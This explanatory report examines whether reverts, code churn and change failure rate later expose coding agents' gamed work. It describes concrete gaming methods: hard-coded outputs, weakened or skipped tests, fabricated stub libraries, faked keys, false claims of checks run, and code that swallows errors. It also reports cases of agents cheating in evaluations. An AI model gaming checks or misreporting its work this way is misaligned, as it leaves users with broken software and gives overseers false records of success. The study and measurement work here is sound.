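# Reverts, code churn and change failure rate as delayed signals of gamed agent work

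## What is a gamed completion, and why is it first recorded as a success?

Reverts, code churn and change failure rate measure what happens to software after a team accepts a change to it. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. Code churn is the share of recently written code that developers change or delete within a set period, often two weeks. Change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail and need immediate intervention. The spread of coding agents has given these measures a second possible use. Coding agents are AI systems that take a software task, edit the code, run commands and submit the result themselves. An agent can make a task look finished without doing it, and the team's records at that point count the task as a success. A measure taken days or months later might register the failure.

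It is not yet clear how well the later measures do this. Most of the field evidence covers agent-written code in general rather than gaming, and much of it describes agents from 2025. The evidence that agents game their tasks comes mainly from test environments, where researchers can check the work against a known answer.

### From ticket to deployment

Suppose an online shop owes a customer a refund of 5,000 yen but pays only 50. Its code divides every amount by 100 to convert cents to dollars, but the yen has no cents. A developer describes the problem in a ticket (a short description of a fault or a wanted feature) and assigns it to a coding agent. On the code-hosting site GitHub, assigning the ticket to GitHub's Copilot agent starts a session. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active Copilot coding agent users* (2026) describes how the developer then appears in the usage figures.

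The agent reads the code, edits it and runs the tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with expected outputs. If all the results match, the run counts as passed, and the task looks like a success for the first time. The agent then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes with a description of what they do. An automatic service usually runs the tests again. A colleague or another AI system may review the PR, and someone with permission merges it into the main version of the code. Finally, the team deploys the new version, releasing it to customers.

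Most telemetry, the automatic record of what agents did, comes from the middle of this path. GitHub's *Pull request throughput and time to merge available in Copilot usage metrics* (2026) announced a count of merged PRs created by the Copilot agent, along with figures on how long PRs take to merge. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, offers its customers similar metrics. Its *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* explains that the company matches Claude Code sessions with PRs, and presents the number merged as a measure of velocity.

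These are reasonable measures of how much work passes through a team. But a merge count only measures how many changes somebody accepted. Even if yen refunds are still wrong the next morning, the ticket shows as closed, the tests show as passing, and the merged PR counts toward the month's total.

### What gaming consists of

A gamed completion is a task that passes its checks, or that the agent reports as done, although the agent did not do the requested work. Researchers mostly use the older term reward hacking, which *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) defines as optimizing a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats it as a special kind of false positive. An ordinary false positive occurs when the tests check too little to catch a wrong solution, whereas in reward hacking the agent actively exploits that gap.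 It is often hard to tell from the finished code which of the two happened.

The agent could game the yen ticket in several ways. It might hard-code the expected output. If the test checks a refund on a 5,000-yen order, one added line can return 5,000 for exactly that order and leave every other yen refund wrong. It might instead edit the test to accept the wrong answer, 50, or mark the test to be skipped. If the repair needs a library from the payment provider and the agent cannot download it, the agent might write a stub, a small module of the same name whose functions return plausible values, and the tests would then run against the stub instead of the real library.

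Treating a symptom as the cause is less blatant. If the ticket came from a nightly job that compares refunds with orders and raises an alert, the agent might silence the alert or correct only that day's refunds, leaving the faulty division in place. Lastly, the agent may claim in the PR description that it ran the full test suite and tried out a refund when it did neither. Unlike the hard-coded line, this false claim can't be found by reading the code, and if the repair happens to be sound, no later failure will expose it either.

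### Evidence from test environments

How often agents do such things depends heavily on whether an honest solution can pass the tests. Gabor and colleagues gave 154 hard programming problems to three commercial agents running 2025 models. Each agent could edit everything in its working folder, which held the problem, a solution file, a set of test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers withheld 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code in 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI in none. On the other nine, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, Codex hard-coded answers in four cases (44%), Claude Code in three (33%) and Gemini CLI in two (22%).

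Claude Code also wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on 20.7% of the clear problems, meaning code that follows some structured approach and works for many inputs but does not solve the problem in general. They class this as misaligned behaviour but do not call it reward hacking. Most of these solutions would never have been recorded as successes, since by their percentages about 24 of the 30 failed tests that the agent could see. Three passed every test, including the held-out ones. At least on this benchmark, such attempts far outnumbered gamed completions, and the extra tests did not catch every solution that had passed the visible ones.

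In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) built small repositories that required a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, such as one on a company server they couldn't reach. The tests could pass only if an agent invented a replacement or altered the tests. SetupX, a setup agent running on the model Qwen3.5 Plus, got the tests to pass in all 16 runs where it had no rule against replacements, and in 15 of the 24 runs where it had one. In one log, the agent recalled the rule and then described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". In another repository, where a test depended on a secret key, the agent made up a key and changed the expected signature in the test to match. SetupX and a second system, Repo2Run, still marked most of the fabricated setups as successful.

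The samples are small, and few tickets are strictly impossible. In the same report, Matter also tested a simpler agent that it built for the purpose. Giving the agent a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem reduced fabrication from 16 of 16 runs to none for both models tested. Without the rule, the reporting channel had no effect, and neither model used it.

Gaming has not risen or fallen steadily with newer models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if it does not reflect the ability the task was meant to test. They confirm a violation only if there is evidence of a concrete mechanism, intent, and a bearing on the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks in code repositories, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation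 was 24% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra.

Luo and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, because the configurations differed and the newest models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks. Another reason not to apply the rates to a workplace is that many violations consisted of reading the reference solution from the repository's version history, and an ordinary ticket has no reference solution there. An agent that copies the true fix will also tend to deliver working code, whereas the later measures are meant to detect code that doesn't work.

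An automated review of the Qwen Team's training runs for one of its own models found tampering with the tests in 3.7% of runs and with the system that runs them in 8.3%. Test tampering was not a reliable way to pass, but 47% of the runs that contained it still passed and earned the reward, compared with 60% of all runs.

The nearest evidence on symptom fixes and unfounded claims of completion comes from the repair of running systems. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in realistic applications with planted faults and graded each repair by how the system behaved after the agent had stopped, under continuing traffic and, where it mattered, after a restart. In 3,000 trials on 20 tasks, 782 repairs were in place when the agent finished but failed after a restart or when the fault was next triggered. On the tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of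 the known fix in 595 trials. They declared the work complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

Much of this is probably honest error. Fu and colleagues tried to identify deliberate exploits, such as knowingly substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting fix, but they relied on AI judges, which agreed poorly in some cases. A log that ended when the agent declared it was finished would have listed all 549 as done, whatever the reason for the shortfall.

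Frequent gaming can make a measurement unreliable. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

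METR's estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when it scored cheating as failure, which is its usual practice. The estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when METR discarded the cheating runs, and to more than 270 hours when it scored cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The model and its runs were the same each time, so the more than twentyfold spread comes entirely from how METR treated cheating. A team that counts passed tests and merged PRs, and can't detect gaming, is scoring cheating as success.

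### Why review may not stop it

A careful reviewer would probably notice a skipped test or a line that returns 5,000 for a single order, but it is less clear how often anyone looks. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent PRs in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars and found no recorded review, by a person or an AI, for 61.4% of them. About 23% more had reviews by AI agents only, so 84% had no recorded human review.

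Even that number is weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because maintainers can read a change and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues could not tell such silent approvals from neglect. When they compared only repositories that had both kinds of PR, 69.9% of agent PRs had no recorded human participation in review, compared with 69.2% of human PRs. This suggests that thin review is a habit of the repositories more than special leniency towards agents. The content of the reviews did differ, since about a quarter of the human comments on agent PRs in those repositories were instructions to an AI agent, compared with fewer than 2% on human PRs.

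Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent PRs with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% by early 2026, which is roughly the steady rate for human PRs. They warn that whether agent work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. That developer was the only person who examined the PR in 40.1% of the agent PRs.

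Some projects are stricter about merging agent PRs than human PRs. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers five repositories in the first half of 2025, where almost all agent PRs came from one agent, Devin. Another account reviewed or commented on 89% of agent PRs and 95% of human PRs. Among PRs that no third party had approved, 12% of agent PRs were merged, compared with 61% of human PRs.

A recorded review can involve little scrutiny. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79.1% of 364 manually inspected merged agent PRs showed neither a round of feedback nor a commit by a reviewer. Reviewers were involved in at least one of these ways in 29 of 49 Copilot PRs, but in only 1 of 167 Codex PRs. It isn't clear that AI reviewers make up for this. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analysed 98 closed PRs that only AI agents had reviewed. In three-fifths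 of them, at most 30% of the review feedback was actionable.

None of this measures whether reviewers catch gaming when they do look. Passing tests and a confident description presumably make a quick approval more likely, and a claim about checks that never ran would appear in the description.

### What to ask of a later measure

Suppose the hard-coded yen fix passes its test, gets a brief approval and goes out to customers. Only later events can expose it, perhaps a second complaint, an urgent patch, or a developer deleting the odd line while working on something else. Any later measure therefore raises three questions. The first is whether it detects the gaming at all, since a count of reverts stays at zero if the team repairs the refund with a new change. The second is how soon it does so, since a fault in yen refunds can go unnoticed until another customer in Japan returns a purchase.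 The third is whether anyone can trace the failure to the agent's change after other people and agents have edited the same file.

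## Which gamed changes leave something for later measures to register?

Before a later measure can count the hard-coded yen fix as a failure, another yen refund has to go wrong and somebody has to notice it. The team then has to repair the code in a way that some measure counts, such as a revert or a follow-up fix (a later PR that repairs a fault introduced by an earlier merged one). Finally, someone has to link the repair to the agent's PR. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the agent's change stays recorded as a success.

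### The chain as a product

The probability that a measure registers a gamed change is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

P(registered) = P(defect) × P(noticed | defect) × P(counted repair | noticed) × P(linked | counted repair)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor covers only the changes that passed the previous step. Noticing includes running the defective code, since most faults appear only then.

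Suppose that 80 of 100 gamed merges each leave a defect, and that people notice 40 of these defects within 30 days. The team reverts 12 of the 40 changes and repairs the other 28 with follow-up fixes. Suppose also that the team can link 60% of the reverts and 60% of the fixes to the original PR. It can then trace 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 of the gamed merges through reverts and 28 × 0.6 = 16.8 through follow-up fixes, for a total of 24. If it tracked only reverts, it would find about seven, even though people had noticed 40 defects.

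Perfect linking would raise the total only from 24 to 40, because in the other 60 cases there was no defect or nobody noticed it in time. The steps also depend on one another. A defect that takes months to notice is probably harder to link, because other people have edited the code in the meantime. It would therefore be a mistake to take each step's average rate from a different study and multiply them.

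Real measures count a later fix only if it meets further conditions. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for follow-up fixes to merged agent PRs from late 2024 to mid-2025. A candidate fix had to be a later PR that was labelled a fix, merged in the same repository within 30 days, and edited at least one of the same files (not counting files that change in nearly every PR, such as changelogs). Human annotators and an AI judge then checked whether each candidate repaired the specific change. Of 4,505 agent PRs, 22.9% had a candidate fix and 4.5% had a verified one. These figures describe agent work in general, not gaming. The rules would miss a repair of the yen refund that merged on day 31, that a developer made as part of a new feature, or that changed only other files.

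### How the forms of gaming differ

The table below shows which later measures might register each form of gaming. Its entries are inferences from how each measure works, not measured detection rates. Rework rate, in the last column, is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a problem in production. An incident is a recorded disruption of a running service.

| Form of gaming | Revert | Code churn within two weeks | Follow-up fix or reopened bug | Change failure rate, rework rate, incidents |
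|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded output | Unlikely for a bug fix, since undoing it restores the old bug | Slight, since the repair replaces only a line or two | Likely once new inputs arrive and the same complaint returns | Only if the wrong output is urgent enough for an unplanned deployment |
| Weakened or skipped test | Unlikely, since nothing breaks | Only if someone soon restores the test | Indirect, since the later fix repairs a different change | Indirect, since the failure counts against a later deployment |
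| Stub in place of a real library | Possible if deployment exposes the missing library | Considerable, since the team replaces a whole file | Likely, since the feature needs the real library | Likely if the deployment fails; rare if the stub ships and returns plausible values |
| Symptom treated as the cause | Unlikely, since undoing it brings the symptom back | Slight, since the real repair may leave the patch in place | Likely when the fault recurs, though perhaps in a different file | Possible, since the recurrence may count as a new incident |
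| False claim in the PR description | None if the code is sound | None, since there is no line to rewrite | Possible if someone looks for the missing change | Rare, since a missing feature seldom disrupts a service |
| Code that hides its own failure | Rare, since nobody knows there is anything to undo | By chance, when someone rewrites the code for another reason | Late, after someone finds wrong or missing data | Rare, since the service appears to work |

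Reverts are a poor signal of gamed bug fixes because a team gains nothing by undoing a false repair. If the developers removed the hard-coded yen line, the one order that now works would fail again. A team has more reason to revert a faked new feature, since that at least takes the broken feature away from customers.

Hard-coding is probably the form of gaming most likely to be discovered later, but this depends on who uses the software. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a case in which a model had to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, store its data where a common standard prescribes. The model hard-coded platform-specific paths, whereas the human fix used a small library that finds the right directory on each operating system. A fix like the model's may pass the tests and then fail on another system. If everyone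 in a company uses the same kind of computer, nobody there will encounter the defect.

Some gaming leaves no defect in the product. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran eight models on nine programming problems with faulty checkers. Without any countermeasure, agents gamed 85 of 360 runs, hard-coding an answer in 50 and tampering with the test files in 35. Gomez counted tampering even when the submitted solution was correct, and in such a case only the test is worse. The split between hard-coding and tampering may be quite different for ordinary tickets, because the benchmark was built on broken checkers.

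### Weakened and mocked tests

A weakened test doesn't cause a failure itself, but it lets later faults through. Suppose an agent marks the yen test as skipped in March, and a colleague accidentally breaks yen refunds in May. The test would have stopped the May change from merging. Instead, the fault reaches customers, the team repairs it, and every later measure attributes the failure to the colleague.

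It isn't clear that agents weaken tests more often than people do. In the broadest comparison, *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied 114,134 PRs merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 Java repositories. They compared PRs with and without traces of an agent within each repository, adjusting for the size of the change. The odds that a PR added tests were 1.50 to 1.58 times as high with an agent. The odds of modifying existing tests were lower (0.70 to 0.76 times as high), as were the odds of deleting them (0.51 to 0.77 times as high). When agent PRs did modify tests, they more often added assertions, which check a result against its expected value.

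This is some evidence that agents don't routinely remove tests that get in their way. It isn't conclusive, because an edit that corrects an outdated expectation and one that accepts a wrong answer both count as modifications. The study also covers only merged PRs, and reviewers may have rejected the most blatant cases.

The presence of tests is also weak evidence in the other direction. In *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found that the share of agent PRs touching a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Like Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, they took their PRs from AIDev, a public dataset of agent PRs on GitHub. They counted any PR that added or modified a test file and did not assess whether the tests were effective, so a PR that loosened an assertion would count as one with tests. Part of the rise may also reflect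 a change in which agents were in use, since all the January PRs came from Devin.

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, also used AIDev but ran the tests. For merged PRs that changed both code and tests, they measured the share of new lines that the test suite executed with and without the agent's test changes. The agent's tests raised that share in only 23 of 64 Java PRs and 136 of 605 Python PRs. Some of the other PRs had no room for improvement, especially in Java. But about three-quarters of the Python PRs without a gain added new tests that executed no additional lines of the agent's change. In the Java PRs that had room for improvement but showed none, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31, though this group has at most 41 PRs and was selected for showing no gain.

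Dipongkor and colleagues had no human baseline, so thin test coverage may not be specific to agents. In the 95 repositories they could build, Milanese and colleagues detected no difference between agent and human PRs in test coverage of the changed production code.

A test can also execute the right lines and still prove little if it uses mocks, which are stand-ins for things the code depends on. A test of the refund code might replace the payment provider with a mock that always accepts the refund. Mocks are normal because they make tests fast and repeatable, but how much the result proves depends on how closely the mock matches the real provider.

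Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They detected mocks by searching for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in names in the code, and 94 of the 100 cases they checked by hand were correct. A passing test in an agent's commit is therefore somewhat more likely to have run against a stand-in, in which case the connection to the real component is first tested in production. The difference does not show that agents use mocks to avoid a failing check.

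### Descriptions that claim absent changes

An agent may also describe work that is not in the PR. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in 23,247 AIDev PRs by five agents. They scored each PR on whether the description's length suited the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. The score fell below their threshold for 406 PRs (1.7%).

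Two annotators classified the mismatches in 432 PRs whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or placeholder text.

The 1.7% is a rough figure. On a validation sample, about a quarter of the PRs that the method flagged were not clear mismatches, and it missed 45% of the clear mismatches. The rate also covers all closed PRs, but only merged ones can produce a later failure. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched PRs, compared with 80.0% of the rest, so 115 of the 18,397 merged PRs, or 0.6%, were mismatched.

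Many of the rejected PRs may have been unfinished work rather than false reports. Copilot opened 234 of the 406 PRs, and only eight of its PRs merged. Haque and colleagues observed that Copilot typically opens a PR with a commit that changes no files. If it then stops early, the PR describes planned work but contains little or no code, so reviewers can reject it quickly.

Two other comparisons are more favourable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agent PR descriptions were, on average, slightly closer in meaning to their code changes than human ones were (0.94 against 0.93 on one measure, 0.83 against 0.78 on another). *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described single commits better than people did, but summarised whole PRs less well. Both results are compatible with a low rate of serious mismatches, because a few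 false descriptions barely change an average. A description that claims a missing yen fix would probably also resemble other changes to the refund code quite closely.

All these methods compare the description with the code, so they miss false claims about test runs and other checks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists a reported case in which an agent excused a skipped step by claiming to have relied on "visual scanning", an ability it did not have. Someone could disprove such a claim by checking the agent's session log.

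When a merged change's description claims work the agent didn't do, the omission can go unnoticed until someone looks for the missing part. If the agent falsely claims to have added refunds in yen, the next customer owed one will expose the omission. But if the missing part is an export of refund records for tax inspections, it could be years before anyone tries to use it.

### Code that hides its own failure

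The hardest case for later measures is code that fails but reports success. Suppose the payment provider rejects a request from the refund function. Normally the rejection raises an error, which stops the function and triggers an alert. An agent can "swallow" the error, which means catching it, writing a line to a log and returning "ok". The shop then records the refund as paid although the customer has received nothing, and there is no incident because nothing crashed or triggered an alert.

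A silent default works similarly. When something fails, the code substitutes a plausible value and continues without reporting the error. Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) describes examples from more than 15 applications that its researchers built with five agent tools, tested as of November 2025. In a journal app, one agent used a placeholder where the app needed a real access key for an AI service. Every request to summarize the day's entry failed, and the user saw a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day" instead. In another case, the code sent the error only to the developer console, which ordinary users don't open, while the screen kept showing "Generating…".

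In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke reports the same habit from his work with Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. He asked an agent to group wiki pages by topic with a particular clustering method. Agents given such a task usually add a simpler fallback in case the method fails, such as sorting the pages alphabetically, and the user may not know which one produced the result.

The best available comparison with human code only partly supports this impression. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) ran an automatic scanner over 955 files from AIDev and 955 files without signs of AI use, matched by language and size. The scanner flagged 263 error-handling problems in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. It found almost no difference in scattered fallbacks (33 against 35) and flagged unsupervised background tasks more often in the human files (96 against 80). Goedecke remarks that fallbacks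 are easy to remove before submitting a PR and do most harm in prototypes, which could explain why files from PRs show no excess of them.

Parris's study has a single author and counts patterns flagged by a scanner, not confirmed defects. Catching an error is sometimes the right design, such as when an online shop should stay open even if its recommendation service is down. The study also did not match files by purpose, and code that calls outside services needs more error handling than code that formats text.

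Both authors suspect training is the cause. Code that keeps running tends to earn a better score than code that stops with an error, so a model could learn to suppress errors without any aim to deceive. Neither author tests this. The cause makes no difference to the later measures, because a suppressed error is equally hard to notice whether the agent was gaming the task or had picked up a bad habit.

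Tests are unlikely to expose the problem before the merge. Dipongkor and colleagues found that 81.0% of the lines agents had added inside error-catching blocks in Python were never run by any test. The figure for Java was 86.0%, but from only 43 lines. After the merge, people depend on reading logs to notice the problem. The evidence on logging is mixed. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) found in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* that agents changed logging code less often than humans in 58.4% of 81 repositories, but when agents did change it, they wrote more log statements than humans relative to the amount of code.

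In the worked example, error-hiding code makes people less likely to notice a defect. If they notice only 8 of the 80 defects, instead of 40, with everything else unchanged, reverts register 1.4 of the 100 gamed merges and follow-up fixes register 3.4. An agent whose code hid its failures would therefore look better on both measures than one whose code crashed.

### Does gaming always come out eventually?

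Later measures may eventually register a defect, because software runs for years, customers try things that no test covers, and developers reread old code. If a defect has a constant probability p of being noticed each month, the probability that someone has noticed it after t months is 1 − (1 − p)^t, which approaches 1 as t grows. After a year, this probability is 72% if p is 10%, and 11% if p is 1%.

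This picture is reasonable for a hard-coded output in code that many people use. It fails when p is zero, when p falls over time, or when the software goes out of use first. For example, p is zero when an agent invents a test run but its repair is sound. Software may go out of use first when a team replaces the whole refund system after two years and deletes the faulty line with it. Code churn would count that deletion if the line was recent enough, but as part of an ordinary rewrite.

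Some defects do no visible harm in ordinary use. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 confirmed security flaws in code that passed its tests, including insecure settings that an agent found and left unchanged. Customers can use such a system for years without trouble until an attacker finds the flaw. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* describes an agent that resolved a type error by commenting out the code that checked the data. The missing check makes no difference until bad data arrives, and the team may then look for the fault in the data.

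A defect can also stay hidden in code that runs all the time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production system that ran AI agents and regularly checked its own rules. A mismatch between two field names made 67 of the checks run empty code, and they all passed for months. Nothing in the account suggests gaming. The fault was found only when someone deliberately broke a rule to validate a new check, and the check still passed.

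Without that deliberate test, the 67 checks would have remained on record as passing. Similarly, it is hard to confirm from experience that gaming is always discovered, because people know only about the cases that were. To estimate how many cases go undiscovered, a team would have to inspect a sample of merged changes that no later measure had flagged.

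## How often is agent-written work reverted?

A revert is the clearest sign that a team regrets accepting a change. Published revert rates for human work range from about 3 in 1,000 merged PRs to more than 1 in 10. Much of that range probably comes from differences in how researchers identify reverts, so agents' revert rates mean little unless the reader knows how the reverts were identified.

### How people make reverts and how researchers find them

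Suppose the shop wants to undo the agent's yen change. A developer can run "git revert" with the commit's hash, the string of characters that identifies it. Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, then creates a new commit that deletes the lines the original added and restores the lines it deleted. The new commit's default message contains the original commit's hash. Someone can also press the Revert button on the merged PR's page, which opens a new PR with the opposite edits. Or a developer can undo the change by hand, but then the edit isn't marked as a revert unless the developer mentions it.

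When a developer clicks the Revert button on a pull request (PR), GitHub creates a branch and names it automatically. *Rise of the Overnight Agents* (Gupta, 2026) gives the format as the word "revert" followed by the original PR's number and branch name. Searching for such names links each revert made with the button to one PR, but misses reverts that developers make on the command line or by hand. If the team later restores the change by reverting the revert, the new branch name points to the first revert, not the original PR.

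A second method searches commit messages. The strict version looks for the word "revert" followed by a hash, as *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) did for patches to the Linux kernel. This is precise, but it misses reverts when the developer rewrites the default message. Looser searches accept any message that seems to describe a revert. They find more reverts but also match messages such as "Revert refund status to pending if payment fails", which describes what the new code does. Without a hash, the researcher also has to guess which earlier change the developer undid.

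The third method ignores labels and checks whether lines have returned to their earlier state. It can detect changes that developers undid by hand, but it needs a rule for changes that were only partly undone. If the agent's PR also added a useful table of currencies, a developer might keep the table and delete only the hard-coded line. Requiring the whole change to disappear would miss this case, but accepting any deleted line would count a lot of ordinary editing as reverts.

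None of these methods detects a silent rewrite, in which a developer replaces the agent's code under a message like "Support currencies without cents". Such rewrites may be much more common than reverts. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) followed 314 merged patches that made code easier to read. Of these, 54 were no longer in the latest version of the file, but only two of the 54 were removed by a lasting revert. The patches were small readability edits, not faulty changes, so the proportion may differ for failed work.

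Reverts are also a minority of repairs. *ReDef* (2025), a dataset of software defects from 22 projects, found about 430,000 reverts among 3.37 million fix-related commits, or roughly 13%. Neither dataset is specifically about agents.

### Comparisons of agents with people

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged PRs in public repositories, dating from December 2024 to July 2025, for 90 days after each merge. It counted a PR as reverted if a later commit to the file the PR had changed most had a revert-style message. By this measure, 11.5% of human PRs, 6.1% of Codex PRs and 14.5% of Devin PRs were reverted.

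A PR can count as reverted when the team reverts a different change to the same file. If a colleague changes the shop's refund file in the month after the agent's yen PR and the team reverts that change, the yen PR counts as reverted too. In a busy file, one revert could count against dozens of PRs, which is probably much of the reason these rates are so high. The method also misses some cases, and Kraishan lists silent rewrites among them.

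The human baseline is also weak because it partly compares different projects. Kraishan took the human PRs from 810 repositories that also had agent PRs, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent PRs (29%) came from those repositories. The low Codex rate does not seem to be due to fewer chances of a stray revert, since the files in Codex PRs received slightly more later commits than those in human PRs.

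Gupta, a co-founder of Greptile, which sells AI code review, counted reverts by branch name among the company's customers' PRs. For merges between 15 March and 14 April 2026, the rates per 1,000 merged PRs were 2.72 for humans, 1.19 for Codex, 1.80 for Claude and 3.50 for Devin. Gupta's text also mentions a rate of 4 per 1,000, but no group in the table has a rate that high, and Greptile's *Agent leaderboard* (2026) repeats the table's figures. The post appeared on 5 May, so even the earliest merges had only about seven weeks to be reverted. Greptile had also reviewed every PR in the data, and teams without such a review step may have different rates.

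| Author of the PR | Kraishan: revert flagged within 90 days | Relative to humans | Gupta: reverts per 1,000 merges | Relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.5% | 1.00 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Codex | 6.1% | 0.53 | 1.19 | 0.44 |
| Claude | 10.5% | 0.91 | 1.80 | 0.66 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 0.99 | 3.41 | 1.25 |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 1.09 | not reported | not reported |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.26 | 3.50 | 1.29 |

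The human revert rates in the two sources differ about fortyfold, so a revert rate by itself is almost impossible to interpret. A rate of 2% for a company's agents would be well below Kraishan's human baseline and well above Gupta's. The ratio of the agent rate to the human rate seems to carry over better between methods, as long as the same method produced both rates. Both sources put Codex at about half the human rate and Devin at about 1.3 times it.

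The agreement is better supported for Codex than for Devin. Gupta's rates imply about 31 reverted Codex PRs, compared with about 71 at the human rate. For Devin they imply about 39, compared with about 30 at the human rate, a gap that could be due to chance. The evidence that Devin's rate is higher comes mostly from Kraishan, whose 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.11 to 1.54. Kraishan's figure for Claude Code is based on only 267 PRs, so the true rate could be well below or well above the human one.

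Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared single commits instead of PRs. They report that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, an open-source agent, the rates were 0.17% for the agent and 0.90% for humans. For OpenHands, another open-source agent, they were 1.38% and 1.03%. They suggest that OpenHands has the higher rate because people often use it in new projects, where experimental commits are more common. The human rate varied from 0.90% to 1.6% across the three sets of projects, so using a baseline from other people's repositories could reverse a comparison, even if the method is the same.

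### Counts that measure something else

*When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.66% of 33,580 agent PRs contain at least one reverting commit. The figure counts PRs with a reverting commit among their own commits, not merged PRs that a team later reverted. A PR's commits normally come before its merge, so many of these reverts were probably corrections during the work. For example, an agent might try one approach to the yen refund, undo it after a reviewer's comment and try another. That PR would count towards the 2.66% even if the final version was sound.

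The differences between agents fit this reading. The share of PRs with reverting commits ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot, and Copilot's PRs also drew the most human reviews and requests for changes in Kraishan's data. Kraishan found no statistically clear difference between Copilot and people after the merge. A high share may partly reflect closer review, which would make it a poor reason to distrust an agent.

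*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of PRs that were themselves reverts at a software company. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling its merged PRs per engineer with AI. PRs per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Meanwhile, the share of PRs that were reverts declined slightly, and it did not rise when individual developers started using AI.

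He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that growing volume dilutes the share of PRs that are reverts. By their estimates, AI use at the level of April 2026 was associated with 1.4 times as many revert PRs per developer and 1.8 times as many PRs overall. If a team merged 1,000 PRs a month and 20 were reverts, the same growth would give it 1,800 PRs and 28 reverts. The share would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, even though the team had eight more reverts a month. The share also lags, because this month's reverts mostly undo changes made when there were fewer PRs.

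In the same study, after the company set its goal, PRs with its "created by AI" label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts than other PRs, adjusted for author, month and size. This means that people rarely used AI to make reverts, presumably because a button already does it. The result doesn't measure how often the team reverted AI-written work.

A study of Cursor's agent had a similar overall result. Cursor reports that merged PRs rose by 39% relative to organisations that did not use its product, with no significant change in the revert rate. LeadDev attributes the study to a University of Chicago researcher and says 24 organisations used Cursor. When reverts are this rare, a test on 24 organisations could easily miss a moderate increase.

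### Why teams revert, and how soon

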